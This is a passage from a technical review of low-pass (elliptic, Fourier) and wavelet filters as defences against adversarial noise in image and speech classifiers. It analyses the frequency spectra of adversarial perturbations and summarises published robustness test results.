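A filter that reuses its own outputs in this way is called recursive. The formula takes 11 multiplications per sample, compared with 29 for the Butterworth filter of order 14. That saving matters in a small radio circuit, but both numbers are negligible next to the computation needed to run a neural network. A defender could therefore get an equally sharp cut-off from another design by raising its order. The elliptic filter has no effect on adversarial noise that other low-pass filters lack.

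### Two perturbing tones

Suppose an attacker adds two steady tones to the recording, one at 6 kHz and one at 2 kHz, each with an amplitude of 0.01 on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1.

The specification guarantees that at most 0.0001 of the 6 kHz tone is left, and the filter above leaves 0.000086. The 2 kHz tone keeps an amplitude of at least 0.0089, and its actual output is roughly that low because 2 kHz lies close to the bottom of a ripple.

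The filter has removed 60 per cent of the perturbation's energy. If the network's error came from the upper tone, the filter has probably corrected it. If it came from the lower tone, the attack still has 89 per cent of its strength. Raising the filter's order would not help, since it only sharpens the edge at 4 kHz. To remove the lower tone, the designer would have to move the edge below 2 kHz, which would also remove the speech between 2 and 4 kHz.

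The elliptic filter's sharper cutoff only helps against noise just above the passband. A 4.5 kHz tone with an amplitude of 0.01 would be reduced to 0.0012 by the Butterworth filter and to 0.0001 by the elliptic one. This would help a defender if adversarial noise were concentrated right next to the frequencies that the network needs. For noise spread from 4 to 8 kHz, the choice of filter makes little difference.

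### Delay and ringing

A recursive filter delays what it lets through, and an elliptic filter delays some frequencies much more than others. In the worked design, the delay is 1.7 samples for the lowest frequencies, 3.9 samples at 3 kHz and about 22 samples at 4 kHz. In a recording, 22 samples last only 1.4 milliseconds. In an image, the same filter would shift a pattern of fine stripes by about 20 pixels relative to the outline of the striped object.

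The filter also rings. If the input jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the output reaches 1.10 on the fourth sample, falls to 0.875 on the seventh and climbs back to 1.09 on the ninth. The oscillation repeats about every four samples and takes 20 samples to shrink to 37 per cent of its size. An edge of 100 brightness levels in a clean image would acquire stripes of roughly 10 levels, which is more than the 8 levels that many tests allow the attacker. A network trained without such stripes may make mistakes because of them, so it makes sense to train the network on filtered inputs.

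Ringing can also make an adversarial perturbation larger, depending on how one measures it. The gain never exceeds 1 at any frequency, so no perturbation can leave the filter with more energy than it had when it entered. Because the filter is linear, the change in its output is simply the filtered perturbation, and

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ = ‖g(δ)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

This is the same L2 guarantee that soft thresholding has with an orthonormal wavelet and a fixed threshold.

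There is no such guarantee for the largest change to any single sample. If the attacker matches the signs of the perturbation to the filter's ringing, the contributions from many samples add up at one point. The worst possible amplification is the sum of the absolute values of the filter's response to a single pulse:

|h₀| + |h₁| + |h₂| + … ≈ 2.57

A perturbation limited to 0.01 per sample can thus reach 0.0257 after filtering, even though its total energy has not grown. A network that was safe against all changes of up to 0.01 per sample might not be safe against the filtered perturbation.

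Filtering the recording forwards and then filtering the result backwards cancels the uneven delay, because the second pass undoes the delays of the first. This requires the whole recording, so it does not work on live sound. It also squares the gain. The passband may now dip by 2 dB, to 0.794. The 2 kHz tone comes out at about 0.0080, and the 6 kHz tone at 0.000001 at most. If the original 1 dB and 40 dB are enough, the designer can assign half of each to each pass, and an elliptic filter of order 3 will do. The ringing remains and now appears on both sides of every edge.

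### Filtering an image by rows and columns

An elliptic filter works on a sequence of numbers, so the usual way to apply it to an image is to run it along every row and then down every column. Pixels take the place of samples, so the passband edge of 4 kHz, a quarter of the sampling rate, corresponds to a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels.

The filter's gain for a two-dimensional pattern is the product of its horizontal and vertical gains. The passband is therefore a square, and a diagonal pattern can get through even if it repeats every 2.8 pixels. A circular or elliptical mask would treat diagonal patterns more like horizontal and vertical ones.

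The perturbations from the earlier wavelet examples show how the two methods differ:

- An elliptic filter of odd order has zero gain at the highest frequency, so it removes a checkerboard of single pixels entirely.
- A checkerboard with squares two pixels wide lies exactly at the passband edge in both directions and keeps 79 per cent of its amplitude. The Haar transform puts this pattern in a different sub-band if it moves by one pixel, whereas the elliptic filter treats it the same wherever it lies, except near the borders of the image.
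- An even brightening of the picture passes through unchanged. With an even order, the gain at zero frequency would be 0.891 in each direction, and two passes would darken every picture by 21 per cent, so an odd order is the better choice for images.

Because the gains are fixed in advance, an attacker cannot manipulate them through the input, as they could a threshold estimated from the image.

The worst-case amplification also multiplies, so one pass along the rows and one down the columns give 2.57², or about 6.6. A perturbation limited to 8 levels per pixel could in principle grow to 53 levels. Few perturbations would come close to this unless somebody designed them to.

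The linear classifier from the beginning shows what the filter might achieve against noise spread evenly over all frequencies. An aligned perturbation of 8/255 shifted its score by 4.72, although a shift of 1 was enough to change the answer. If the signs of the weights follow no pattern, the perturbation is spread evenly in this way, and running the filter from the worked example forwards and backwards along both rows and columns would reduce the shift to about 0.97. If the image also consists almost entirely of low frequencies, its own score would barely change, and the classifier would narrowly give the right answer.

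The filter only just prevents the wrong answer here, and that assumes the attacker does not know about it. An attacker who did could choose the signs to suit the filtered weights and produce a shift of about 1.5, which is enough to change the answer again.

### The missing test

Searches of the literature on images, speech, ECG and EEG recordings, and radio signals found no study that names an elliptic filter as its defence against adversarial noise. The case for using one depends on theory and on tests of related filters.

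The missing test could be run with existing software. The *art.preprocessing.audio* module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, places a recursive filter in front of a model and lets the user choose the coefficients. A user could enter the coefficients of the worked design and run the standard attacks.

Elliptic filters have worked well against ordinary noise. *EEG Signal Analysis for Diagnosing Neurological Disorders Using Discrete Wavelet Transform* compared several filters for cleaning brain recordings before classification, including Butterworth and Chebyshev designs. An elliptic filter that passed 0.1 to 60 Hz produced the best results. The interference came from sources such as power lines, mobile phones and breathing. Unlike adversarial noise, it was not aligned with a classifier's weights, so the result is weak evidence of how well elliptic filters would work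 against adversarial noise.

Two studies of speech systems use filters close to the worked design. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested a low-pass filter with a passband up to 4 kHz and a stopband from 4.5 kHz, almost exactly the edges of the fifth-order elliptic filter above. The study gives only these edges, not the type of design. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, give a cut-off at 7 kHz and a stopband from 7.5 kHz, and also do not name the design.

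The elliptic design would matter much less for the filter of Pizarro and colleagues, although its gap is also 500 Hz wide. The bilinear transform stretches frequencies near the top of the range, so ξ is about 2.02. With the same 1 dB and 40 dB limits, a Butterworth filter would need order 8, a Chebyshev filter order 5 and an elliptic filter order 4.

*PhantomSound* (2023), a paper on attacking voice assistants, names a Butterworth filter of order 6 with a cut-off at 4 kHz, which cuts off much less sharply than the elliptic filter in the worked design. At 16,000 samples a second, and taking the cut-off as the usual point where the gain has fallen by 3 dB, it would let through about 9 per cent of a tone at 5 kHz, compared with at most 1 per cent for the elliptic filter. An elliptic filter with the same cut-off might therefore stop noise just above 4 kHz that survived the Butterworth filter,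 but it would make no difference to noise that survived below 4 kHz.

*FIRM* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used randomisation and recursive filters, a class that includes digital elliptic filters, to detect adversarial audio. *Dompteur* (2021) put a 200 to 7,000 Hz band-pass filter in front of a speech recogniser and notes that an attacker can still hide noise inside that band.

How far such results apply to an elliptic filter depends mainly on the band edges. Two filters of different types let through nearly the same frequencies if they have the same band edges and similar tolerances. Their ringing and their delays near the passband edge may differ, and a network could be sensitive to either. Still, an elliptic filter would be unlikely to succeed where a Butterworth or Chebyshev filter of equal sharpness had clearly failed.

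## Where adversarial noise lies in the frequency spectrum

An elliptic low-pass filter helps only if most of the noise lies above its cutoff. Wavelet thresholding leaves the coarse LL sub-band unchanged, so it can't remove noise there. Both defences therefore depend on adversarial noise being mostly high-frequency. Measurements by several groups conflict on whether it is, partly because the groups measured different things.

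### Patterns that come from the network

Kapoor and colleagues studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. They used Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, and two networks, ICNet and FCN. For each attack, they computed a perturbation for each of the 2,975 training images, took the Fourier transform of each perturbation and averaged the amplitudes.

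On ICNet, the average noise spectrum showed a regular grid. Nearly every image and all four types of attack produced the same grid, although the attacks have different aims. Varying the size limit from 5 to 20 levels and the number of steps from 10 to 50 mainly changed the strength of the pattern. On FCN, the spectrum was box-shaped.

The grid probably comes from the way attackers compute the noise. The gradient passes backwards through every layer of the network, and layers that resize an image can leave periodic traces in the gradient. ICNet resizes its data at six points. When Kapoor and colleagues changed the interpolation method at these points, the grid changed, and more advanced methods weakened it.

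Such a grid has peaks both above and below the cut-off, and a low-pass filter would let the lower ones through.

### A Wiener filter built from the patterns

The Wiener filter can suppress individual frequencies, so it suits a grid better. Its formula requires the power of the clean image and of the perturbation, which a defender does not know for a new image. Kapoor and colleagues calculated the gain at each frequency for every training image, then averaged it over the images and then over the attacks. This can work only if the ratio of image to noise at a given frequency is similar across images.

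They scored the result by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by the total area they cover, then averages over the classes. Without an attack, ICNet scored 67.25 per cent and FCN 48.48 per cent. Under attacks with an L-infinity limit, the filter raised the score by an average of about 6 points on ICNet and 3 on FCN, and it lowered the score on clean images by only half a point. The best alternative, which averages similar patches of an image, raised the score by 5.8 points on ICNet but only 0.6 on FCN.

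A filter fitted to a single attack did better still, with gains of 8 and 3.4 points, even though five of the six attacks in the test were not used to fit it. The combined filter, fitted to L-infinity attacks, also did better against an L2 attack than the methods it was compared with. These results support the claim that the pattern depends more on the network than on the attack. However, the gains are modest, and a defender who replaced the network would have to fit a new filter.

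### Removing one sub-band at a time

A spectrum shows where the energy of a perturbation lies, but not which part of it causes the errors. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this second question in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*. They computed PGD perturbations against the classifier ResNet-152 for 10,000 photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. They split each perturbation into its four wavelet sub-bands, deleted some of them and added the rest to the clean image.

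Because the image itself stays intact, the experiment shows what a filter could achieve if it removed the noise from those sub-bands perfectly and destroyed no detail. The network classified about 79 per cent of clean images correctly. Its accuracy on the attacked images was:

| Sub-bands removed from the noise | Limit 8/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 2% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
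| LH | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| HL | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| HH | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| LL, LH and HL | 70% | 70% | 70% | 72% |

Among the single sub-bands, the coarse one mattered most. Niu and colleagues also removed all three detail sub-bands together and concluded that this was not enough either. This is discouraging for wavelet thresholding, which can at best remove all the noise from the detail sub-bands.

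The last row shows that the noise in HH does little harm by itself. This seems to depend on where the remaining noise lies in the spectrum as well as how much of it there is. In a separate test, Niu and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of an FGSM perturbation in the pixels, and accuracy at 8/255 rose only from 11 to 17 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks.

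### Confining the noise to chosen frequencies

The attack in that experiment could use every sub-band. It may have put little harmful noise into HH because noise there was ineffective, or because the other three sub-bands were easier to exploit. *WaveTransform* (Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence on this by confining attacks to chosen sub-bands, with a limit of 8/255, and measuring the remaining accuracy.

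CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and Tiny-ImageNet contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing. The experiments used ResNet-50, except on Fashion-MNIST, where they used a much smaller network.

| Sub-bands attacked | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.38% | 75.29% | 87.88% |
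| LL | 3.11% | 0.01% | 59.04% |
| LH | 7.10% | 0.01% | 78.51% |
| HL | 6.56% | 0.01% | 72.73% |
| HH | 13.77% | 0.54% | 80.56% |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.03% | 0.01% | 70.04% |
| All four | 0.16% | 0.01% | 58.36% |

An attack on HH alone left the Tiny-ImageNet network at 0.54 per cent accuracy, whereas the HH part of an ordinary PGD perturbation left Niu and colleagues' network at 70 per cent under the same limit. The networks and images differ, but the gap is very wide. Networks can be highly vulnerable in a sub-band that the standard attack hardly exploits.

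For a filter, the LL row is the worrying one, because an attack on LL alone was nearly as effective as an attack on everything. (The confinement was not quite strict. Each run began with random noise across the whole image, and keeping the pixels within the limit pushes some of the change into other sub-bands.)

Anshumaan and colleagues also tried a defence that smooths the early layers of the network. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD by 30 points. Under their own attack on all four sub-bands, the defence slightly lowered accuracy, from 0.16 to 0.11 per cent. A smoothing defence that helps against PGD may thus fail against another attack of the same size.

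Defences that had won a competition had a similar weakness. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested perturbations on 1,000 images, confining them to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. One setting kept 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, or about 18 per cent of the coefficients. Low-frequency attacks always beat the other three kinds, including the random selection, so their success did not come merely from having fewer coefficients to search.

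The targets included a network that had undergone adversarial training, or training on attacked images. Sharma and colleagues attacked it alone and behind each of the four best preprocessors from a 2017 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The preprocessors were a trained denoiser, one that randomly resized and padded the image, one that made several changes including shifts and rotations, and one that applied median smoothing. The attacker knew the network but did not know about the preprocessor.

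Low-frequency perturbations defeated these defences far more often than unrestricted ones did, and the winning denoiser gave no protection against them. Against an undefended network, however, restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it. Sharma and colleagues infer that the defences had reduced the network's vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies, where standard attacks place much of their perturbation.

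People could see the low-frequency noise at the limit of 16/255, which is a drawback for the attacker, but they could still recognise the pictures. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) reports that such noise is imperceptible on larger images. The paper used a limit of 4/255 for those images, which may explain the disagreement.

More recent work also finds effective noise at both low and high frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 400 samples at 8/255. PGD succeeded in 79 per cent of cases when confined to low frequencies and 82 per cent when confined to high ones. The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) computes its noise through an image generator's compressed representation. On 100 images, this noise lay close to zero frequency, while noise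 from ordinary pixel attacks spread to much higher frequencies. A defender who sets a cut-off from PGD spectra therefore assumes that the attack will have a similar spectrum.

### High relative to the image

When PGD noise on an ordinary network is called "high-frequency", this can mean that most of its energy is at high frequencies, or only that it has a larger share there than clean images do. *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) compared the spectra of 5,000 clean images with those of their PGD perturbations. The images had most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas the perturbations' energy was spread almost evenly. The paper used this difference to argue for a low-pass filter, although the perturbations were high-frequency only in the second sense.

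Adversarial noise is high-frequency only relative to natural images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) state that they use "high" and "low" in this relative sense. Gaussian noise therefore counts as high-frequency, even though it is equally strong at every frequency.

The power of natural images falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, as *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) notes. Relative to the image, a perturbation with the same power at every frequency is therefore about 10,000 times as powerful in a pattern that repeats 100 times across the picture as in one that repeats once.

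An ideal low-pass filter with the same passband as the worked elliptic design keeps horizontal and vertical patterns that repeat every 4 pixels or more. On a 224 by 224 image that follows the 1/f² rule, it would keep about 87 per cent of the image's energy, excluding its average brightness. It would keep 25 per cent of the noise's energy, and so half its amplitude.

The relative measure correctly shows that the filter removes a larger share of the noise's energy than of the image's, but the half of the noise that remains may still be harmful. PGD at 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit, reduced the accuracy of Niu and colleagues' network to 0.5 per cent. An attack computed for that limit would be more effective than a larger attack scaled down to it, but the result shows how little noise an attacker may need.

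Some other measurements need the same care. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* reports that damage to an image's amplitudes and phases tends to grow steadily with frequency. Noise spread evenly across frequencies would produce this effect in the phases, because images are usually weaker at high frequencies and the same disturbance shifts the phase of a weak component more than that of a strong one. *TESSER* (2025), which computes perturbations on vision transformers, reports that high frequencies make up about 45 to 47 per cent of its smoothest perturbations. It calculates this share from the logarithm of the spectrum, which shrinks the difference between strong and weak frequencies, so the figure is not a share of the energy.

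*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) argues from theory that an attacker who wants a small distortion should concentrate on high frequencies. It derives a lower bound on the distortion of the pixels, and only low-frequency changes raise this bound. But raising a lower bound does not necessarily raise the distortion itself. The L2 length of a perturbation depends only on its total energy, whatever the frequency, so an L2 limit alone gives the attacker no reason to prefer high frequencies.

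### The images a network learns from

Maiya and colleagues argue that the belief that adversarial noise is high-frequency grew partly out of early successes with blurring and JPEG compression as defences, most of them on CIFAR-10. They measured how strongly each of 64 frequencies in a PGD perturbation affects a network's output, averaged over whole validation sets. This measures the network's sensitivity to each frequency rather than the noise's energy.

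High frequencies mattered most for ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, while low and middle frequencies mattered most for those trained on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. The main experiments used ResNet-18, but the pattern also held for VGG-16, resized images and attacks with an L2 limit.

Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images after deleting 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. A network can apparently learn CIFAR-10 quite well from fine detail, which an attacker can then exploit.

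Datasets differ in many ways besides frequency, so these comparisons alone can't establish the cause. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes a cleaner test that flipped the frequencies of the CIFAR-10 training images, so that low became high and high became low. During adversarial training of a DenseNet-121 network on these images, the perturbations flipped as well, with nearly all their energy at high frequencies.

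This is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that the image matters little, because they compared images within a single collection of street scenes, whereas the flipping experiment changed all of the network's training data.

### Architecture and training

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them, seem to be vulnerable at lower frequencies than convolutional networks such as ResNet. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) passed attacked and clean images through low-pass filters with a series of cut-offs.

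Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 classified attacked and clean images equally well at the lowest cut-offs. As the filter let in more frequencies, accuracy on the PGD images rose to a peak of around 40 per cent and then fell to zero. Three vision transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate on clean images than on attacked ones at low frequencies, so a low-pass filter can help them less.

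The method can make low-frequency noise look harmless if the network already misclassifies most blurred images, because the noise then has little accuracy left to reduce. Blocking the low frequencies instead is not a valid check, because they are closely tied to the image's class, an objection Maiya and colleagues had raised to earlier work of this kind. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by exchanging frequency bands between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images without blurring either. The middle and high frequencies again caused most of the loss in accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, but the low and middle frequencies caused most of it after adversarial training.

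Attacked images computed on the adversarially trained network had more low- and middle-frequency content than those computed on the ordinary one. They also had a smaller excess of high frequencies over clean images, but some excess remained even though lower frequencies caused most of the damage.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the evidence for convolutional networks remains contradictory. Chen and colleagues again attribute the harm to the middle and high frequencies. Huang, Lin and colleagues found that the low-frequency part of the perturbation did most of the harm (*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, 2023). Like Niu and colleagues, they filtered only the perturbation. This avoids blurring the image, so their result is probably the better guide.

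Huang and colleagues also tested an idea that matters to anyone who plans to put a low-pass filter in front of a network, which is to train the network on filtered images. They trained one ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, one on images that had lost the upper half of the frequencies in each direction, and one by adversarial training. Then they measured accuracy on clean images, with and without the filter, and under PGD at 8/255:

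| Training | Clean, unfiltered | Clean, filtered | PGD, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.43% | 46.71% | 0.0% |
| Filtered images | 92.03% | 91.45% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial training | 81.98% | 78.63% | 51.69% |

Training on filtered images nearly eliminated the loss of clean accuracy caused by the filter, but it did not improve robustness. Averaged over 2,000 test images, the perturbations had shifted towards the low frequencies that the network now relied on. The adversarially trained network also relied mainly on low frequencies, so this reliance cannot explain its robustness.

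Huang and colleagues ran PGD without a filter in front of the network, but the spectra suggest that even a perfectly sharp filter would have let most of the noise through, because most of it lay inside the passband. This can happen even when the attacker does not know about the filter, because the gradients of a network trained on filtered images already point towards the frequencies that the filter keeps.

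## Tests on image classifiers when the attacker does not know of the filter

A filter can be useful without restoring the clean image, as long as it changes the attacked image enough for the network to return to its original answer. Between 2018 and 2025, several groups measured how often this works against attackers who don't know of the filter. Their results range from almost complete recovery to almost none, depending on the size of the noise, how much fine detail the classifier needs, and whether the classifier was trained on filtered images.

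### Six filters in front of Inception

In 2018, Shaham and colleagues compared six filters, one at a time, in front of an unchanged Inception-v3, using images from a security competition. Two of the filters used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few patterns that account for most of the variation, either in the whole image or in small patches. The clean accuracy was:

| Filter | Setting | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
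|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Soft thresholding | bior3.1 wavelet, Matlab's automatic threshold | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Wavelet approximation | LL sub-band only, one level | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| JPEG | quality 23% | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Low-pass | Fourier coefficients within radius 65 | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| PCA, whole image | 36 components | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| PCA, patches of 13 by 13 | 13 components | 73.0% | 81.1% |

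Wavelet approximation discards all first-level detail coefficients and enlarges the rest to full size. This lowered Inception-v3's accuracy by only one point more than soft thresholding did, so the network hardly depends on the finest detail in photographs of this size.

The low-pass filter did worse, but it also kept a smaller share of the coefficients. On a 299 by 299 image, a circle of radius 65 contains about 15 per cent of the Fourier coefficients, whereas the LL sub-band contains 25 per cent of the wavelet coefficients. The table therefore doesn't prove that wavelets preserve more of what the network needs than a Fourier filter that keeps the same share would.

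Shaham and colleagues used three attacks: FGSM, its iterative version, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The FGSM limits on the change to each pixel ran from 0.005 to 0.09 of the pixel range, or about 1 to 23 levels out of 255. To vary the strength of C&W, they multiplied its perturbations by a constant.

When the attacker knew the network but not the filter, JPEG mostly repaired at least as many attacked images as any other filter, whatever the attack and its size, although another filter damaged clean images least. Soft thresholding came second overall, but both it and patchwise PCA beat JPEG against the largest FGSM perturbations. All these results slightly overstate how well the filters work, because Shaham and colleagues chose each filter's settings to do well in this gray-box test.

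In the black-box test on Inception-v4, once the noise was large enough to do much damage, JPEG compression helped against both forms of FGSM but not against C&W. Soft thresholding helped against iterative FGSM and C&W. Low-pass filtering and PCA did poorly against all three attacks. This suggests that an elliptic filter may also do poorly, since it is a fixed low-pass filter.

For the white-box test, Shaham and colleagues devised the "filtered gradient attack", which aims the perturbation at what the filter lets through. If the columns of a matrix D are the waves or wavelets that the filter keeps, the attacker replaces the gradient ∇L with

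DDᵀ∇L

which is the same gradient with everything else removed. A second attack, known as BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), computes the gradient at the filtered image and then applies it to the original image, as if the filter had changed nothing. JPEG did best against both attacks.

This ranking may be unreliable, partly because each attack took only a single FGSM step. The filtered gradient attack also used the sign of the filtered gradient. This sign jumps between −1 and +1 even where the gradient is smooth, which brings back some of the high frequencies that the filtering had removed.

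The formula suits filters that always keep the same waves, but the coefficients that JPEG and soft thresholding delete depend on the image. Running the gradient through these filters deletes the gradient's small coefficients, which may not be the ones the filter would delete from the image. The attack on JPEG was therefore less well matched to its filter than the attack on the low-pass filter was.

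### What wavelet denoising adds to Pixel Deflection

Pixel Deflection, also from 2018, combines wavelet denoising with a cruder method, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with others from a small window around them. Prakash and colleagues made 100 replacements per image, changing about 0.1 per cent of the pixels, and then applied the BayesShrink denoiser with its fixed noise level.

The replacements fell mostly on the background. Prakash and colleagues located the object with activation maps, which show the parts of an image that the network uses as evidence for a class. An attack may have changed the network's top prediction, so they took a weighted average of the maps for the five most likely classes, giving each class half the weight of the one before. They were less likely to replace pixels that the averaged map marked more strongly.

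The tests used ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The results cover only the 76 per cent of photographs that the network classified correctly before any attack. The table below gives the size of each perturbation as its L2 norm divided by that of the image. If pixel values are typically around half the range, a size of 0.05 changes each value by about 6 of the 256 levels. The last two columns give the majority answer over ten random runs.

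| Attack | Size | No defence | Wavelets only | JPEG only | Replacement only | Replacement and wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 98.7% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 20.0% | 40.6% | 49.1% | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.03 | 14.1% | 31.2% | 49.1% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 26.3% | 61.1% | 67.8% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| JSMA | 0.02 | 25.5% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
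| L-BFGS | 0.02 | 12.1% | 67.2% | 71.8% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| C&W | 0.04 | 4.8% | 95.4% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

DeepFool and L-BFGS, like C&W, look for short perturbations that change the answer, while JSMA makes large changes to a few influential pixels.

Wavelet denoising on its own gave results similar to those in Shaham and colleagues' tests. It damaged clean images less than JPEG did but repaired fewer attacked ones, except under C&W. Its success rate ranged from 31 per cent under iterative FGSM to 95 per cent under C&W. The size of the noise alone can't explain this range, because the C&W noise was larger than the DeepFool noise but much easier to undo.

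Most of the combined defence's effect came from pixel replacement. Averaged over the six attacks, replacement alone reached 88.3 per cent accuracy, and adding wavelets raised this by only 2 points. With just ten pixels replaced, the defence classified 75.7 per cent of FGSM images correctly in a single run. Replacing 10,000 pixels lowered this to 69.1 per cent and reduced accuracy on clean images by about 20 points.

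Replacing ten of roughly 90,000 pixels removes almost none of the noise, so noise removal can't explain why it works. Many of the attacked images were apparently so close to the class boundary that a small change returned them to the right class. This makes sense for attacks that stop just past the boundary, as iterative FGSM did here, but is more surprising for plain FGSM, which takes one full step wherever the boundary lies.

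Whether wavelet denoising helped the defence depended on how the threshold was chosen. Without denoising, the average was 88.3 per cent. BayesShrink raised it to 90.4 per cent, but SUREShrink, which chooses thresholds by estimating the squared error, lowered it to 87.5 per cent, and the universal threshold lowered it to 79.6 per cent.

With hard thresholding, accuracy was only 38 per cent on attacked images and 39.5 per cent on clean ones. The threshold must have been far too high, so the result is weak evidence about hard thresholding in general.

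Prakash and colleagues also replaced the wavelet step with four other denoisers. In single runs, wavelets averaged 87.5 per cent over the six attacks, and the best alternative, deconvolution, averaged 85.1 per cent.

These figures look higher than Shaham and colleagues' would because they count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The 81.5 per cent under FGSM corresponds to about 62 per cent of all the photographs. Prakash and colleagues also called their attacks white-box because the attacker knew the network's weights, but the attacker ignored the defence. The defence failed in a later re-evaluation against attackers who knew of it.

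### How much detail a small image can lose

Inception could classify large photographs without their finest detail. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect of removing fine detail from images of 32 by 32 pixels. The defender has no access to the classifier's weights or training data, and so cannot retrain it. Instead, the defender sends it synthetic images, trains a copy on its outputs, and uses the copy to compute practice attacks.

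The filter applies a two-level Daubechies wavelet transform. It keeps the whole coarse sub-band and the largest k per cent of the detail coefficients, and sets the rest to zero. This is hard thresholding with a threshold that adapts to each image.

To choose k, the defender tries each value from 1 to 50 on the synthetic images. C(k) is the share of clean images on which the classifier gives the same answer with and without the filter. A(k) is the share of attacked images that, after filtering, get the answer the classifier gave for the clean original. C(k) rises with k as more of the image survives, while A(k) rises at first and then falls as more noise gets through. The defender picks the value at which

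C(k) + A(k)

stops rising noticeably. This was 16 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

The attacker also trains a copy of the classifier, but with the filter already in place, and computes the noise on that copy. The attacker has no description of the filter but learns some of its effects, so this test is harder for the defence than one with a fully unaware attacker. The table shows the accuracy of an AlexNet classifier on CIFAR-10 when the attacker's copy was also an AlexNet and the noise was limited to 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

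| Detail coefficients kept | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 82.58% | 2.19% | 8.55% |
| 50% | 82.58% | 3.33% | 10.44% |
| 16% | 77.92% | 14.04% | 21.34% |
| 8% | 69.89% | 18.30% | 27.73% |
| 4% | 59.14% | 16.03% | 25.08% |
| 2% | 50.17% | 14.14% | 21.92% |
| 1% | 42.75% | 8.72% | 15.80% |
| None | 31.19% | 4.68% | 9.35% |

Removing half of the detail coefficients did not affect clean accuracy, but it hardly hindered the attack either. Removing more helped until about 8 per cent were left. Beyond that point, the filter caused more errors than it corrected.

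In the last row, where the filter left only an 8 by 8 coarse image, the network classified 31 per cent of clean images correctly, and PGD still made it misclassify most of those. The attacker's copy had learned from the filtered system, so the noise was probably concentrated in the coarse content that the filter lets through.

The rule for choosing k gives equal weight to accuracy on clean and attacked images. By that standard, 16 per cent was a good choice, since clean and PGD accuracy add up to 92.0 there, compared with 88.2 at 8 per cent and 85.9 at 50 per cent. A defender who cares more about attacks would prefer 8 per cent, which gains 4 points under PGD but loses 8 points on clean images.

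Keeping the large detail coefficients matters more than keeping many of them. In a related test, keeping a random 16 per cent of the detail coefficients gave a clean accuracy of 42.6 per cent, and keeping the smallest 16 per cent gave 31.3 per cent, about the same as keeping none.

On SVHN, the filter lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 94.5 to 94.2 per cent, compared with 4.7 points on CIFAR-10. Digits are simple shapes with strong edges, so recognising them probably depends less on faint detail than recognising animals and vehicles does. Accuracy under PGD rose from 38 to 49 per cent, although the perturbation limit was only 4/255.

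Nayak and colleagues also replaced the wavelet filter with a Fourier low-pass filter and chose its radius by the same rule. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between the wavelet approach and what an elliptic filter would do to an image. On CIFAR-10:

| Filter | Clean | PGD from a smaller copy | PGD from an AlexNet copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.58% | 4.53% | 2.19% |
| Fourier low-pass, radius 11 | 79.14% | 10.86% | 4.03% |
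| Wavelets, 16% of detail | 77.92% | 24.55% | 14.04% |

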